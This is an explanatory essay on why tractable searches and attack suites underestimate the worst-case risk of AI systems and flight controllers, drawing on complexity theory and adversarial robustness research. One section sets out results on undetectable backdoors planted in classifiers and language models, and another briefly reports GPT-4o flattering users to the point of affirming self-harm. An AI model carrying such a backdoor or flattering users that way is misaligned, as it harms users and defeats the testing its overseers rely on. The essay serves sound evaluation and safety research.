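# When tractable stand-ins for the worst case underestimate risk in AI safety analysis

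## The worst case, the searches that stand in for it, and the shortfall

In safety analysis, the worst case is the largest loss a system can produce under any input, attacker or operating condition the analysis allows. Engineers want this figure when even one failure would be unacceptable, such as an aircraft controller becoming unstable at a single combination of speed and fuel load, or a language model giving weapons instructions to a single persistent user. The exact figure is usually infeasible to compute, so analysts use the result of a tractable procedure, called a stand-in, instead. Most stand-ins are searches, which return the worst failure they find, and that failure may be milder than the worst one that exists. The shortfall is the true worst case minus the value the stand-in returns.

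In symbols, let X be the set of allowed cases and L(x) the loss in case x. The worst case is

R* = max L(x), over all x in X.

Average risk weights each case by how often it comes up, and a tester can estimate it by drawing a few hundred random cases and taking the mean. This method does not work for the maximum. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion runs. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, so the tester will almost certainly see the same results as for a system that never fails. An attacker, however, can search for the bad input deliberately instead of sampling at random.

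The set X comes from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker or the environment is allowed to do. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For an image classifier, a common threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the network and lets them change each pixel by at most a small amount. A value of R* is meaningful only alongside a threat model, because enlarging X can raise R* but never lower it. Testers who break a system with an input from outside X may have learned something important, but they have not shown that R* is high.

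### Bounds from below and from above

Suppose a tester tries only the cases in S, a subset of X. The largest loss in S cannot exceed the largest loss in X, because every member of S is also a member of X. The tester therefore has a lower bound on risk: a value that the worst case certainly reaches, since the tester can point to a failure that bad. Proofs work from the other side. The analyst swaps X for a larger set that is easier to handle, or L for a simpler function that is never smaller, and solves the easier problem. The answer is an upper bound on risk, a value that the worst case provably does not exceed. Put together:

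largest loss in S ≤ R* ≤ proved ceiling.

The shortfall is at most the difference between the two outer numbers. The left-hand number alone doesn't show how large it is.

Analysts underestimate risk when they treat the left-hand number as R*. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes risk measured with a particular attack as "biased downwards", and calls the gap between this measurement and the true risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. One image-recognition defence kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation but fell to 0% under a stronger attack in the paper's retest.

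Real-time software must respond before a deadline, so its programmers need to know the longest time a task can take. They have worked with both lower and upper bounds on that time for decades. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, explains that timing a subset of the possible runs will in general underestimate the maximum, while analysing an abstract model of the program gives an upper bound that overestimates it. They want an upper bound to be safe, meaning never below the true maximum, and tight, meaning close to it. A common industrial habit is to take the longest measured time and add a margin of, say, 20%. The Hamburg University of Technology's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* calls this highly unsafe, because nothing guarantees that the measured inputs came close to the worst one.

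Engineers can't always identify the worst case by intuition, either. Wilhelm and colleagues report that on the Motorola ColdFire 5307 processor, a cache miss (a delay while the processor fetches an instruction from slower memory) could make the whole task finish sooner. The delay kept the processor from mispredicting what to run next, which would have added more time than the miss did.

AI evaluators broadly accept the same asymmetry. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats it as common knowledge that tests establish only a lower bound on capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, and that established methods cannot estimate it with high confidence. It cites an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how far GPT-4o would go in flattering its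 users, even affirming self-harm.

Papers on adversarial robustness often count the cases that survive an attack, so an upper bound on robustness is a lower bound on risk. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, used attacks to find the upper bound and proofs to find the lower one. Against defences that treat a given prompt the same way every time, their attack left robustness near 0%, so it could have underestimated the risk only slightly. Against defences that alter the prompt at random, robustness stayed above 60%. Chen and colleagues distrust the second figure because the attacker could add 20 tokens (word fragments), enough to change what the prompt appears to ask for, and they think the randomness mostly hampered the search. Their proof for one randomised safety detector covered 6.41 replaced tokens on average. For longer additions,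 neither the attack nor the proof establishes how bad the worst case is.

### Enumeration, attack suites and red teams

Enumeration means trying every member of X. Where this is feasible, it gives R* exactly, with no shortfall. For a function with a finite set of inputs, checking all of them amounts to a proof. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Edsger Dijkstra allowed this exception to his remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A calendar routine that has to handle any date within 10,000 years of today has about 7.3 million possible inputs, which a laptop can check. Prompts are far too numerous to enumerate, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens yields 10^100 different strings of 20 tokens.

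A fixed attack suite is a standard list of attacks. The tester runs every attack on each test case and keeps the worst result. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, cites two other benchmarks that used a set of 11 attacks because the worst possible attack was unknown, and it objects to the computation needed to attack every image 11 times. Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases on which an attack obtains the forbidden behaviour within a stated number of attempts. Suites make systems easy to compare, but they become outdated. Researchers developed the attacks and chose their default settings against the defences of the time, so Carlini and colleagues warn that these attacks may work poorly or fail altogether on a new defence. They insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or tunes against the defence being tested.

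A red team is a group of people who search a system for vulnerabilities and ways to misuse it. Unlike a fixed list of inputs, a red team can adjust what it tries in response to what the system does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red teams may still miss important classes of risk, and their results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use. The prompts they try are a sample of what attackers might try later, but hardly a random one. How much a session without failures can establish about the failure rate is a statistical question. Kaur (2026) adds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as the model, so changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the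 same.

### Search, coverage and scoring errors

Search error is the shortfall that arises because a search misses the worst member of the set it covers. In tests of AI capability, it often comes from weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of memory bugs known as buffer overflows. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the bugs in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. The original 5% was a valid lower bound on the model's capability, but it greatly underestimated the maximum.

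Coverage error is shortfall that arises because the set searched leaves out cases that matter. For example, in 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American testing body, introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side strikes a barrier. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* reports that 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which earned a good rating afterward. IIHS then ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings. Only the 2016 Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating, and the others ranged from poor to acceptable. The driver-side measurements were accurate, but more of them would not have shown how well the SUVs protected the passenger. After IIHS added a passenger-side test, 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned good ratings on it, according to IIHS's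 *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). These were different models from the SUVs, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the idea that carmakers work on what the test measures.

Scoring error arises when the loss or the judge overstates or understates how harmful an outcome is. A cook who probes the coldest part of every roast may still serve undercooked meat if the thermometer reads high, or put good meat back in the oven if it reads low. Language-model tests need a human or automatic judge to decide which replies are harmful. Some judges only look for the wording of a refusal, so they count a confused, useless answer as a success for the attacker and may miss a reply that opens with an apology and then complies. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites evidence that benchmark scores can change when evaluators replace the judge but keep the same replies. Scoring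 error can make even a search confined to X report a value above R*.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, break down the shortfall for image classifiers in a similar way. In their account, testers allow only small pixel changes, which leaves out other alterations a viewer would not notice. The search then fails to find the worst of the allowed changes. It also falls short because it is guided by a smooth substitute for the real loss, and the substitute may peak somewhere else. All of these lower the estimate. The substitute loss is not quite a scoring error in the sense used here, since Xia and colleagues still judge the final image by whether the classifier gets it wrong.

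### A worked example on a grid

Take a system with one setting, x, between 0 and 1, and let its loss be

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.7 · max(0, 1 − |x − 0.437|/0.02).

The loss is 0.2 almost everywhere, but near x = 0.437 it rises to 0.9 in a triangular peak 0.04 wide at the base. The worst-case loss R* is 0.9, while the average loss is 0.214.

A tester who tries 11 evenly spaced points (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on) finds a loss of 0.2 at every one, because the tent fits between 0.4 and 0.5. The shortfall is 0.7, all of it search error. A second tester who tries 101 evenly spaced points includes x = 0.44, where the loss is 0.2 + 0.7 · (1 − 0.003/0.02) = 0.795, which reduces the shortfall to 0.105. Adding a 20% safety margin would raise the second tester's figure to 0.954, above the true worst case of 0.9, but would raise the first tester's only to 0.24.

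To get a ceiling, the tester needs to know something about f between the grid points. Suppose a proof shows that its slope never exceeds 35, the steepness of the tent's sides (0.7/0.02). Every x lies within half a spacing of some grid point, so the loss cannot be higher than the grid maximum plus 35 times half the spacing.

| Grid points | Lower bound | Proved ceiling | Shortfall | Width of bracket |
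|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 35 × 0.05 = 1.95 | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| 101 | 0.795 | 0.795 + 35 × 0.005 = 0.97 | 0.105 | 0.175 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 35 × 0.0005 = 0.9175 | 0 | 0.0175 |

Ten times the work makes the bracket ten times narrower. (The finest grid has no shortfall because 0.437 happens to be one of its points. The tester would only know that R* lies between 0.9 and 0.9175.)

Everything on the right depends on the slope limit, which is often unknown in practice. *Global Search Based on Efficient Diagonal Partitions* (2011) addresses this situation and mentions several approaches to specifying the limit. Estimating it from the test results is risky. The 11 readings in the example are identical, so a tester who inferred the slope limit from them would get zero and report a "ceiling" of 0.2.

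The other difficulty is the number of settings. With d settings, a grid of the same fineness has 101^d points, which is 10,201 for two settings and about a million for three. For ten settings it is 1.1 × 10^20, or some 3.5 million years of work at a million evaluations a second. Placing the points more cleverly does not help if the tester knows only the slope limit. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves that guaranteeing an error of at most ε under a slope limit K takes at least (K/2ε)^d evaluations. For K = 35 and ε = 0.175, the guarantee that the 101-point grid gives, this comes to 100^d. This is because, if the space is divided into 100^d cells and every test returns the same value, any untested cell could still contain a peak 0.175 high without contradicting the results.

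### Ceilings that are too high to use

If f is a probability of failure, the 11-point ceiling of 1.95 is correct but useless, because no probability exceeds 1. Upper bounds in real work can also be too loose to be useful. Wilhelm and colleagues note that timing analysis starts from a map of the program that includes paths the program can never take, for example because they require two contradictory conditions. Unless the analysis rules out these paths, the bound may include time for them. An engineer who relies on a loose bound may reject a sound design or pay for a faster processor than the task needs.

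A separate objection, which applies even when the bound is tight, is that R* is the wrong thing to design for. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) derives a worst-case limit on a network's error when some of its parts fail, and finds this limit too harsh a standard for ordinary conditions, where an average-case estimate comes closer to the expected error. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that training a model against worst-case disturbances can be overly conservative and reduce its ordinary performance, and they propose requiring robustness to most disturbances instead of all of them. That seems reasonable when the disturbances come from weather or sensor noise, but much less so when they come from an attacker, who will look for the few that the requirement leaves out. The proposal also requires someone to know which inputs the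 system will meet in use. A good worst-case guarantee removes that need, which *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) counts among the main benefits of worst-case analysis.

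## Why the exact worst case is usually out of computational reach

A huge number of cases doesn't by itself make the maximum hard to find. A map with a few hundred junctions has far too many routes to list, but a satnav finds the shortest one almost at once because its algorithm rules out most routes without examining them. A similar shortcut for neural networks or control systems would make R* easy to compute. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need, gives strong reasons to think that no such shortcut works for every system.

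### What NP-hard means

Complexity theorists usually count a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n. For n = 300, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs 27 million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 2 × 10^90. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. The class NP contains those in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if nobody knows how to find the proof quickly.

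3SAT is a standard example. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations, as in "a or b or not c". Checking one choice is quick, but n variables allow 2^n choices, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If it also belongs to NP, as 3SAT does, it is NP-complete. Researchers usually prove a new problem NP-hard by giving a reduction from 3SAT, which is a polynomial-time way to translate any 3SAT formula into an instance of the new problem with the same answer.

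These results make exact computation look hopeless only if P ≠ NP, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved in late November. That same week, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

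### Attacking a ReLU network, and proving it safe

A ReLU network consists of units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and replace a negative result with 0. If every unit passed on its sum unchanged, the network would be linear, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that the problem would then reduce to linear programming, which computers solve in polynomial time. The replacement with 0 makes the problem hard because each unit can be active or inactive, so n units allow up to 2^n patterns, each with its own linear problem. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 prototype networks for a drone collision-avoidance system. Each had 300 ReLUs, so checking the patterns one by one could mean solving about 2 × 10^90 linear problems for a single network.

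Katz and colleagues also argued that checking such properties is NP-complete. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identifies and repairs flaws in the proof, and shows that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an adversarial attack on a ReLU classifier exists, meaning a change to an image, within a stated limit, that makes the classifier change its label. The problem is in NP because anyone can check an altered image by running the network. To show that it is NP-hard, they turned a 3SAT formula into a classifier.

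The image has one pixel for each variable. Every pixel starts at 1/2 and may move by up to 1/2, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. The network treats a pixel above 1/2 as true and any other as false, then evaluates the formula. ReLUs can do the logic: when a, b and c are each 0 or 1,

a and b = max(0, a + b − 1),

a or b or c = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

and "not a" is just 1 − a. The network gives the image label 1 if the formula comes out true and label 0 if it doesn't, except that the starting image always gets label 0. An attack therefore succeeds exactly when it finds a satisfying assignment. With the clauses "a or b or not c" and "not a or not b or not c", for instance, the image (1, 0, 0) makes a true and the other two variables false. Both clauses hold, so the label changes. A program that could quickly decide whether any such classifier has an adversarial image would decide 3SAT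 just as quickly.

Deciding whether a classifier is robust, meaning that no adversarial image exists, is coNP-complete. For problems in coNP, every "no" answer has a short proof. Here that proof is a single adversarial image, whereas a proof of robustness has to cover every image the attacker could produce. Most complexity theorists believe that coNP differs from NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs. If they are right, some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness, and a better method of searching for proofs would not help. A lower bound on risk is therefore easy to check once somebody has found a failure, but the proof of a tight upper bound may be too long to write down.

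Even approximating a ReLU network's maximum output is NP-hard for any multiplicative factor, however large, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units divides its input space into at most roughly 100^d regions, where d is the number of inputs, and is linear within each. The number of regions can therefore grow about as fast as the 101^d grid points in the earlier worked example, so checking them all is practical only for a few inputs. Froese and colleagues show that this kind of enumeration is essentially the best possible method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, states that 3SAT requires exponential time.

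The general problem is even harder for transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) considers whether any input makes a transformer encoder accept. For a sufficiently expressive class of encoders and inputs of any length, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. If input length is limited, the problem is NP-complete. Deployed language models have such a limit, so the obstacle for them is presumably running time.

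### Why robust training may be harder than attacking

A developer who trains a robust network must find weights for which every allowed input keeps its label, while an attacker needs only one input that changes it. Marro and Lombardi prove that the developer's problem is complete for the complexity class Σ2P, even when the network only has to be robust on a single image. Σ2P contains the problems that would be in NP if the solver could get instant answers to NP questions.

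The proof uses the same kind of formula, but some of the variables are weights and the rest are pixels. The developer has to set the weights so that no choice of pixels makes the formula true. The theorem requires the weights to come from a specified set. Without a restriction like this, the problem would be trivial, since a useless network that gives every image the same label would be perfectly robust.

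Complexity theorists conjecture that Σ2P contains problems strictly harder than any in NP. If so, even a machine that instantly found an attack whenever one existed would not give defenders a fast method that always found robust weights. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this difference in difficulty helps explain why researchers have broken so many published defences. That is plausible, but there may be other causes, several of which they list. Attackers can study the finished model and concentrate on one input at a time, while defenders must also keep the model accurate.

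The attacker's advantage also depends on the developer having to fix the defence in advance. Marro and Lombardi describe an alternative, Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on each input as it arrives and flags the input if a small change would alter its label. If the built-in attack is exact, no change within the chosen limit can produce a wrong label without being flagged. Finding a larger change that produces an unflagged wrong label is Σ2P-complete, while running the check is only NP-hard, so the attacker now has the harder problem. However, the defender must solve an NP-hard problem for every input, and if the underlying model isn't very robust, the check will flag many ordinary inputs.

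### Stability margins in control

Control engineers ran into the same obstacle before neural-network researchers did. They want to know how wrong their model of a system, such as an aircraft, can be before the control loop becomes unstable. The inverse of the structured singular value, written μ, is the size of the smallest modelled error that makes the loop unstable. A high μ means a small margin, so an analyst who underestimates μ will think the aircraft is safer than it is.

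Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* that computing μ is NP-hard when the errors include real parameters, such as an uncertain mass. They rewrote a known hard problem, maximizing a quadratic function that can have many local peaks, as a question about a control loop. The limits on the function's variables became the uncertainty, and its value became the loop's performance. *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation* (1998) extended the result to problems with only complex errors, which can shift the timing of a signal as well as its strength.

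Approximating μ is also NP-hard when the parameters are real. Fu showed in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* that it is NP-hard even to decide whether μ is zero, meaning that no error of the modelled kind, however large, destabilises the loop. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always returned a lower bound of at least one-millionth of μ. The bound would be zero exactly when μ was zero, so the algorithm would answer the NP-hard question. The same argument works for any fixed fraction, and for upper bounds too. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time search can guarantee to find any fixed fraction of μ on every problem.

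Purely complex errors are easier to handle. Fu notes that a polynomial-time method gives an upper bound that exceeds μ by at most a factor proportional to the size of the problem. Even with real parameters, such a guarantee may matter less than it seems, since ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, reports that fast algorithms give very accurate lower bounds on its benchmark problems.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

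A search that sometimes misses the worst case would be less dangerous if we had a reliable limit on how far it falls short. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that efficient testing cannot provide such a limit for models in general. The paper studies a dishonest trainer who hides a backdoor in a classifier. Anyone with the secret key can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. To anyone without the key, the classifier appears normal.

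Their first theorem concerns black-box testers, who can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model. Every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient black-box tester can tell from the honest one. The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

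Goldwasser and colleagues also consider testers who can see every weight and all the training data. Against these testers, they prove undetectability only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features. One proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography, are hard. The other assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few of many variables, is hard. Neither proof covers networks whose layers were all trained in the ordinary way.

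According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later work by Kalavasis and colleagues extends the result for visible weights to a class of neural networks and to language models. Their proof needs a much stronger assumption, that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from.

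The black-box theorem implies that no efficient black-box search can give a useful bound on the shortfall for every possible model. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A perfectly robust classifier then has an R* of 0, while its backdoored twin has an R* of 1 because every input has an adversarial version. An efficient black-box search will almost certainly find no failures in either model and give the same report on both. Any upper bound on the shortfall in that report must be at least 1 to be true of the twin, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

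If a backdoor is undetectable even to someone who can see the network's weights, it also limits what an efficient verifier can prove. A sound verifier never certifies an unsafe network, so it must reject the backdoored one. If it is also efficient, it cannot tell the backdoored network from the honest one, so it must nearly always reject the honest network too, even if that network is robust.

Defenders can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input, which removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. The defender must know roughly how large a change the backdoor needs, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose backdoor has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. When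 computing power is limited, defence is impossible if the class of functions is rich enough to support obfuscation, but it can be feasible for some classes that are too hard to learn.

Rare triggers can defeat black-box testing even without cryptography. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in testing but common in use. The paper proves limits on how accurately any black-box evaluator can estimate the risk of such models, even one that bases each query on earlier answers.

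### Hard instances and typical ones

If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances. A proof of NP-hardness doesn't establish how common those instances are or whether anyone would build one. Marro and Lombardi point out that they chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice. Results about typical networks would need assumptions about the training data and are much harder to prove.

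Results on real networks are more encouraging. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks despite the 2^300 possible patterns of ReLU activation, because their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs. On small image classifiers, Marro and Lombardi found that standard attacks came within a few per cent of the exact answer on average.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that some neural networks remain hard to verify exactly even after a little random noise is added to their weights. In linear programming, by contrast, such noise does make hard instances easy for the simplex method, which explains why the method works well in practice. Soltanalian builds networks from formulas that either are satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. With m clauses, the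 network's maximum output is at least m/60 above the safety threshold in the first case and at least m/60 below it in the second. He then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it is usually too small to close the gap, and the correct answer stays the same with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was fast on average after the noise, whatever the original network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3SAT. Soltanalian adds that this doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

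The backdoor theorems depend on a different special case, in which the trainer plants the backdoor on purpose. A company that trained its own model honestly need not assume the model has a backdoor, unless somebody tampered with the training. But it can't use black-box tests to prove to an outsider that the model has none.

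## Checking aircraft controllers at corner points and grid points

Aircraft manufacturers have to judge whether a controller is safe even though no known fast method always finds the exact stability margin. Designers often make fighters naturally unstable to improve their performance, so a computer must constantly correct the aircraft to keep it flyable. The computer follows a control law, a set of rules for turning pilot commands and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. Before flight tests begin, the manufacturer must show the authorities that the control law works for every mass, balance and aerodynamic error allowed for in the analysis. Engineers call this flight clearance.

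Selier, Fielding and colleagues (2004), in *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, ask "In which region of the flight envelope is the aircraft safe to fly?" The flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) that the aircraft may use. If the controller fails in part of the envelope, the manufacturer can improve it or forbid pilots to fly there. This restriction removes cases from X, the set of allowed cases, until the worst one left is acceptable.

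A controller is considered safe here if it keeps the aircraft stable with some margin to spare. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker the control loop's response could become before the aircraft became unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, the loop could tolerate. A typical rule requires a gain margin of 6 dB (a factor of two) when every parameter has its expected value, and 4.5 dB (a factor of about 1.7) for every allowed combination of parameter errors. A stand-in for the worst case underestimates the risk if it gives too large a margin.

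### The corner check

European manufacturers traditionally choose p uncertain parameters, such as the pitch inertia or the position of the centre of gravity, and set a minimum and a maximum for each. They then test every combination of these extremes. Two parameters give four combinations, the corners of a rectangle, and p parameters give the 2^p corners of a box. The engineers record the worst result and repeat the tests at other speeds, altitudes and angles of attack until they have covered a grid of flight conditions.

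Checking only the corners finds the worst case in the box only if it lies at a corner. This is guaranteed if the loss always rises, or always falls, as any one parameter increases while the others stay fixed. From any point in the box, the analyst could then move each parameter in turn to one of its ends without lowering the loss, and would finish at a corner. The argument fails when an intermediate value is the most dangerous. For example, a very short gust may pass before an aircraft has time to respond, and a very long one builds up slowly enough for the controller to counter it, so a gust of intermediate length can do the most harm. Checking a grid of flight conditions relies on a similar assumption, that the loss between grid points is not much worse than at the points themselves.

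Corner checks are still in use. *Linear Stability Analysis of an INDI Pitch-Rate Controller under Model Mismatch* (2026), which studies a tilt-rotor drone, discards unstable controller settings with a quick test and then evaluates the margins of the rest at the corners of the uncertainty box. Each additional uncertain parameter doubles the number of corners to evaluate.

### Worst cases inside the box

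Between 1999 and 2002, the European research group GARTEUR compared the corner check with newer methods on realistic aircraft models. One modelled a Harrier jump jet flying at speeds from 200 knots down to a hover. Bates, Mannchen and colleagues, in *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (2004), analysed its pitch control at seven flight conditions with five uncertain parameters: the centre of gravity, the pitch inertia and three aerodynamic coefficients that could each be wrong by 20%. They checked the 32 corners and also used μ analysis, which covers the whole continuous range of every parameter.

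At three of the seven conditions, the worst case for the stability margin was not at a corner, and the corner check overestimated the worst-case margin in all three. At one of them, μ analysis and the corner check both put the three aerodynamic coefficients at or very near 1, on a scale where −1 is a parameter's minimum and 1 its maximum. But μ analysis put the inertia at 0.09 and the centre of gravity at 0.14, close to the middle of their ranges, while the corner check put them at −1 and 1. The search error therefore came from the second and third most influential of the five parameters.

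The clearest numbers come from a test that disturbed several control loops at once. The corner method gave margins of 15.5 dB and 41.2°, and μ analysis gave 13.97 dB and 37.86°. Using the corner method, the engineers would have believed that the loop gains could change about sixfold, when μ analysis allowed only fivefold. Bates and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. μ analysis considered every combination of gain and phase changes, while the traditional method tried only the corner points of the region that the aircraft must withstand. The region used for μ analysis was also slightly larger, so part of the difference comes from a stricter test rather than search error. They do not say how much each reason contributed, so 1.5 dB and 3.3° are best read as the most that the corner method could have missed relative to μ analysis in this test.

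On another criterion, which limits how fast any instability may grow, the two methods gave almost identical results, and all seven conditions passed. In the one example with published figures, the worst case found by the corner check was very slightly stable, while the one found by μ analysis was very slightly unstable. At the reported growth rate, that instability would take about two and a half hours to double, which a pilot would hardly notice. The criterion deliberately permits slow growth, so missing the instability did not change the result. Requiring a margin gives similar protection against a modest search error, unless the true margin is already near the limit.

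### Parameters the corner check leaves out

Engineers have to keep p small because of the doubling. They usually vary one parameter at a time to see which matter most, and analyse those. The others stay at their expected values, so the analysis never tests what happens when many apparently minor errors combine.

Varga, in *Optimisation-Based Clearance* (2002), measured the effect of this omission on HIRM+, a generic fighter model used in the same GARTEUR project. He considered eight combinations of speed and altitude, each at 51 angles of attack from −15° to 35°. With five uncertain parameters for pitch, the corner check needed at most 2^5 × 8 × 51 = 13,056 evaluations, and with six for roll and yaw it needed 26,112. The full sets had 9 parameters for pitch and 15 for roll and yaw.

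For comparison, Varga searched for the worst case with an optimiser. He turned each criterion into a signed distance, positive when the aircraft passed and negative when it failed, and the optimiser adjusted the parameters to minimise that distance. His main optimiser estimated the slope of the distance at the current point, moved downhill, and repeated this until it could make no further progress. The number of evaluations depends on how many steps the optimiser takes and grows much more slowly than 2^p.

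The table gives running times on Varga's 400 MHz computer for two tests of the tailerons, the tail surfaces that move together to control pitch and in opposite directions to control roll. The corner-check times for the full sets are estimates, made by doubling the measured time for each added parameter.

| Test | Uncertain parameters | Corner check | Optimised search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, small set | 5 | 3.6 hours | 5.5 hours |
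| Pitch, full set | 9 | about 2.4 days | 11.9 hours |
| Roll, small set | 6 | 7.0 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Roll, full set | 15 | about 150 days | 15.3 hours |

With the small sets, the two methods cleared almost the same flight conditions. The search found many worst cases inside the box, as on the Harrier, but they were seldom bad enough to turn a pass into a fail. In a few places the corner check was stricter, apparently because some of its combinations broke limits on load factor or control-surface travel and so counted as failures.

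The search found many more failures with the full sets of parameters. In the roll test with only six parameters, both methods had cleared an unbroken range of angles of attack up to at least 30° at most of the eight combinations of speed and altitude. At three of these, adding the missing parameters cut the range off at 23° or 24°. Since both methods had agreed on the six parameters, the loss was almost entirely coverage error, and a finer search of those six would not have found these failures.

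A test of how easily pilot and aircraft fall into a shared oscillation in roll gave an even larger difference. At one combination of speed and altitude, both methods gave the aircraft the top handling grade at all 15 angles of attack it could fly, but with the full set of parameters it kept that grade at only three. The aircraft still earned the second grade, which was all the benchmark required. On some other criteria the extra parameters made almost no difference, so the size of the coverage error on one test is a poor guide to its size on another.

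Even the failures Varga found with the full sets give only a lower bound on risk, because his optimiser may have missed worse ones.

### Where a local optimiser stops

A local optimiser moves step by step from a starting point, like a walker in fog who looks for the highest summit by always going uphill. The walker will reach the top of some hill but can't tell whether another is higher.

Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite, in *Hybrid Evolutionary Optimisation Methods for the Clearance of Nonlinear Flight Control Laws* (2005), demonstrated this on ADMIRE, a Swedish simulation of a single-engine fighter. They simulated a sudden pull on the stick, held for ten seconds, and looked for the combination of five parameters that produced the highest angle of attack. They ran a local optimiser from the centre of the box and from two opposite corners. All three runs ended with the mass, centre of gravity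 and two aerodynamic coefficients at their maximum values. The pitch inertia, which could vary by up to 20% either side of nominal, ended 6% above nominal in one run, 18% above in another and 13% below in the third. The peak angle of attack had many local maxima as the inertia varied, and each run had stopped at a different one. Only the run that ended at 18% had found what later searches suggested was the true worst case, an angle of 36.09°. Because the inertia there was below its 20% limit, this point was not a corner of the box, and a corner check would have missed it.

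Global optimisers try to avoid this trap by keeping many candidate points at once and making random jumps. Menon and colleagues ran several of them 100 times each:

| Method | Average simulations per run | Runs that found the worst known case |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 4,485 | 65% |
| Differential evolution | 3,086 | 90% |
| Genetic algorithm combined with a local optimiser | 2,011 | 92% |

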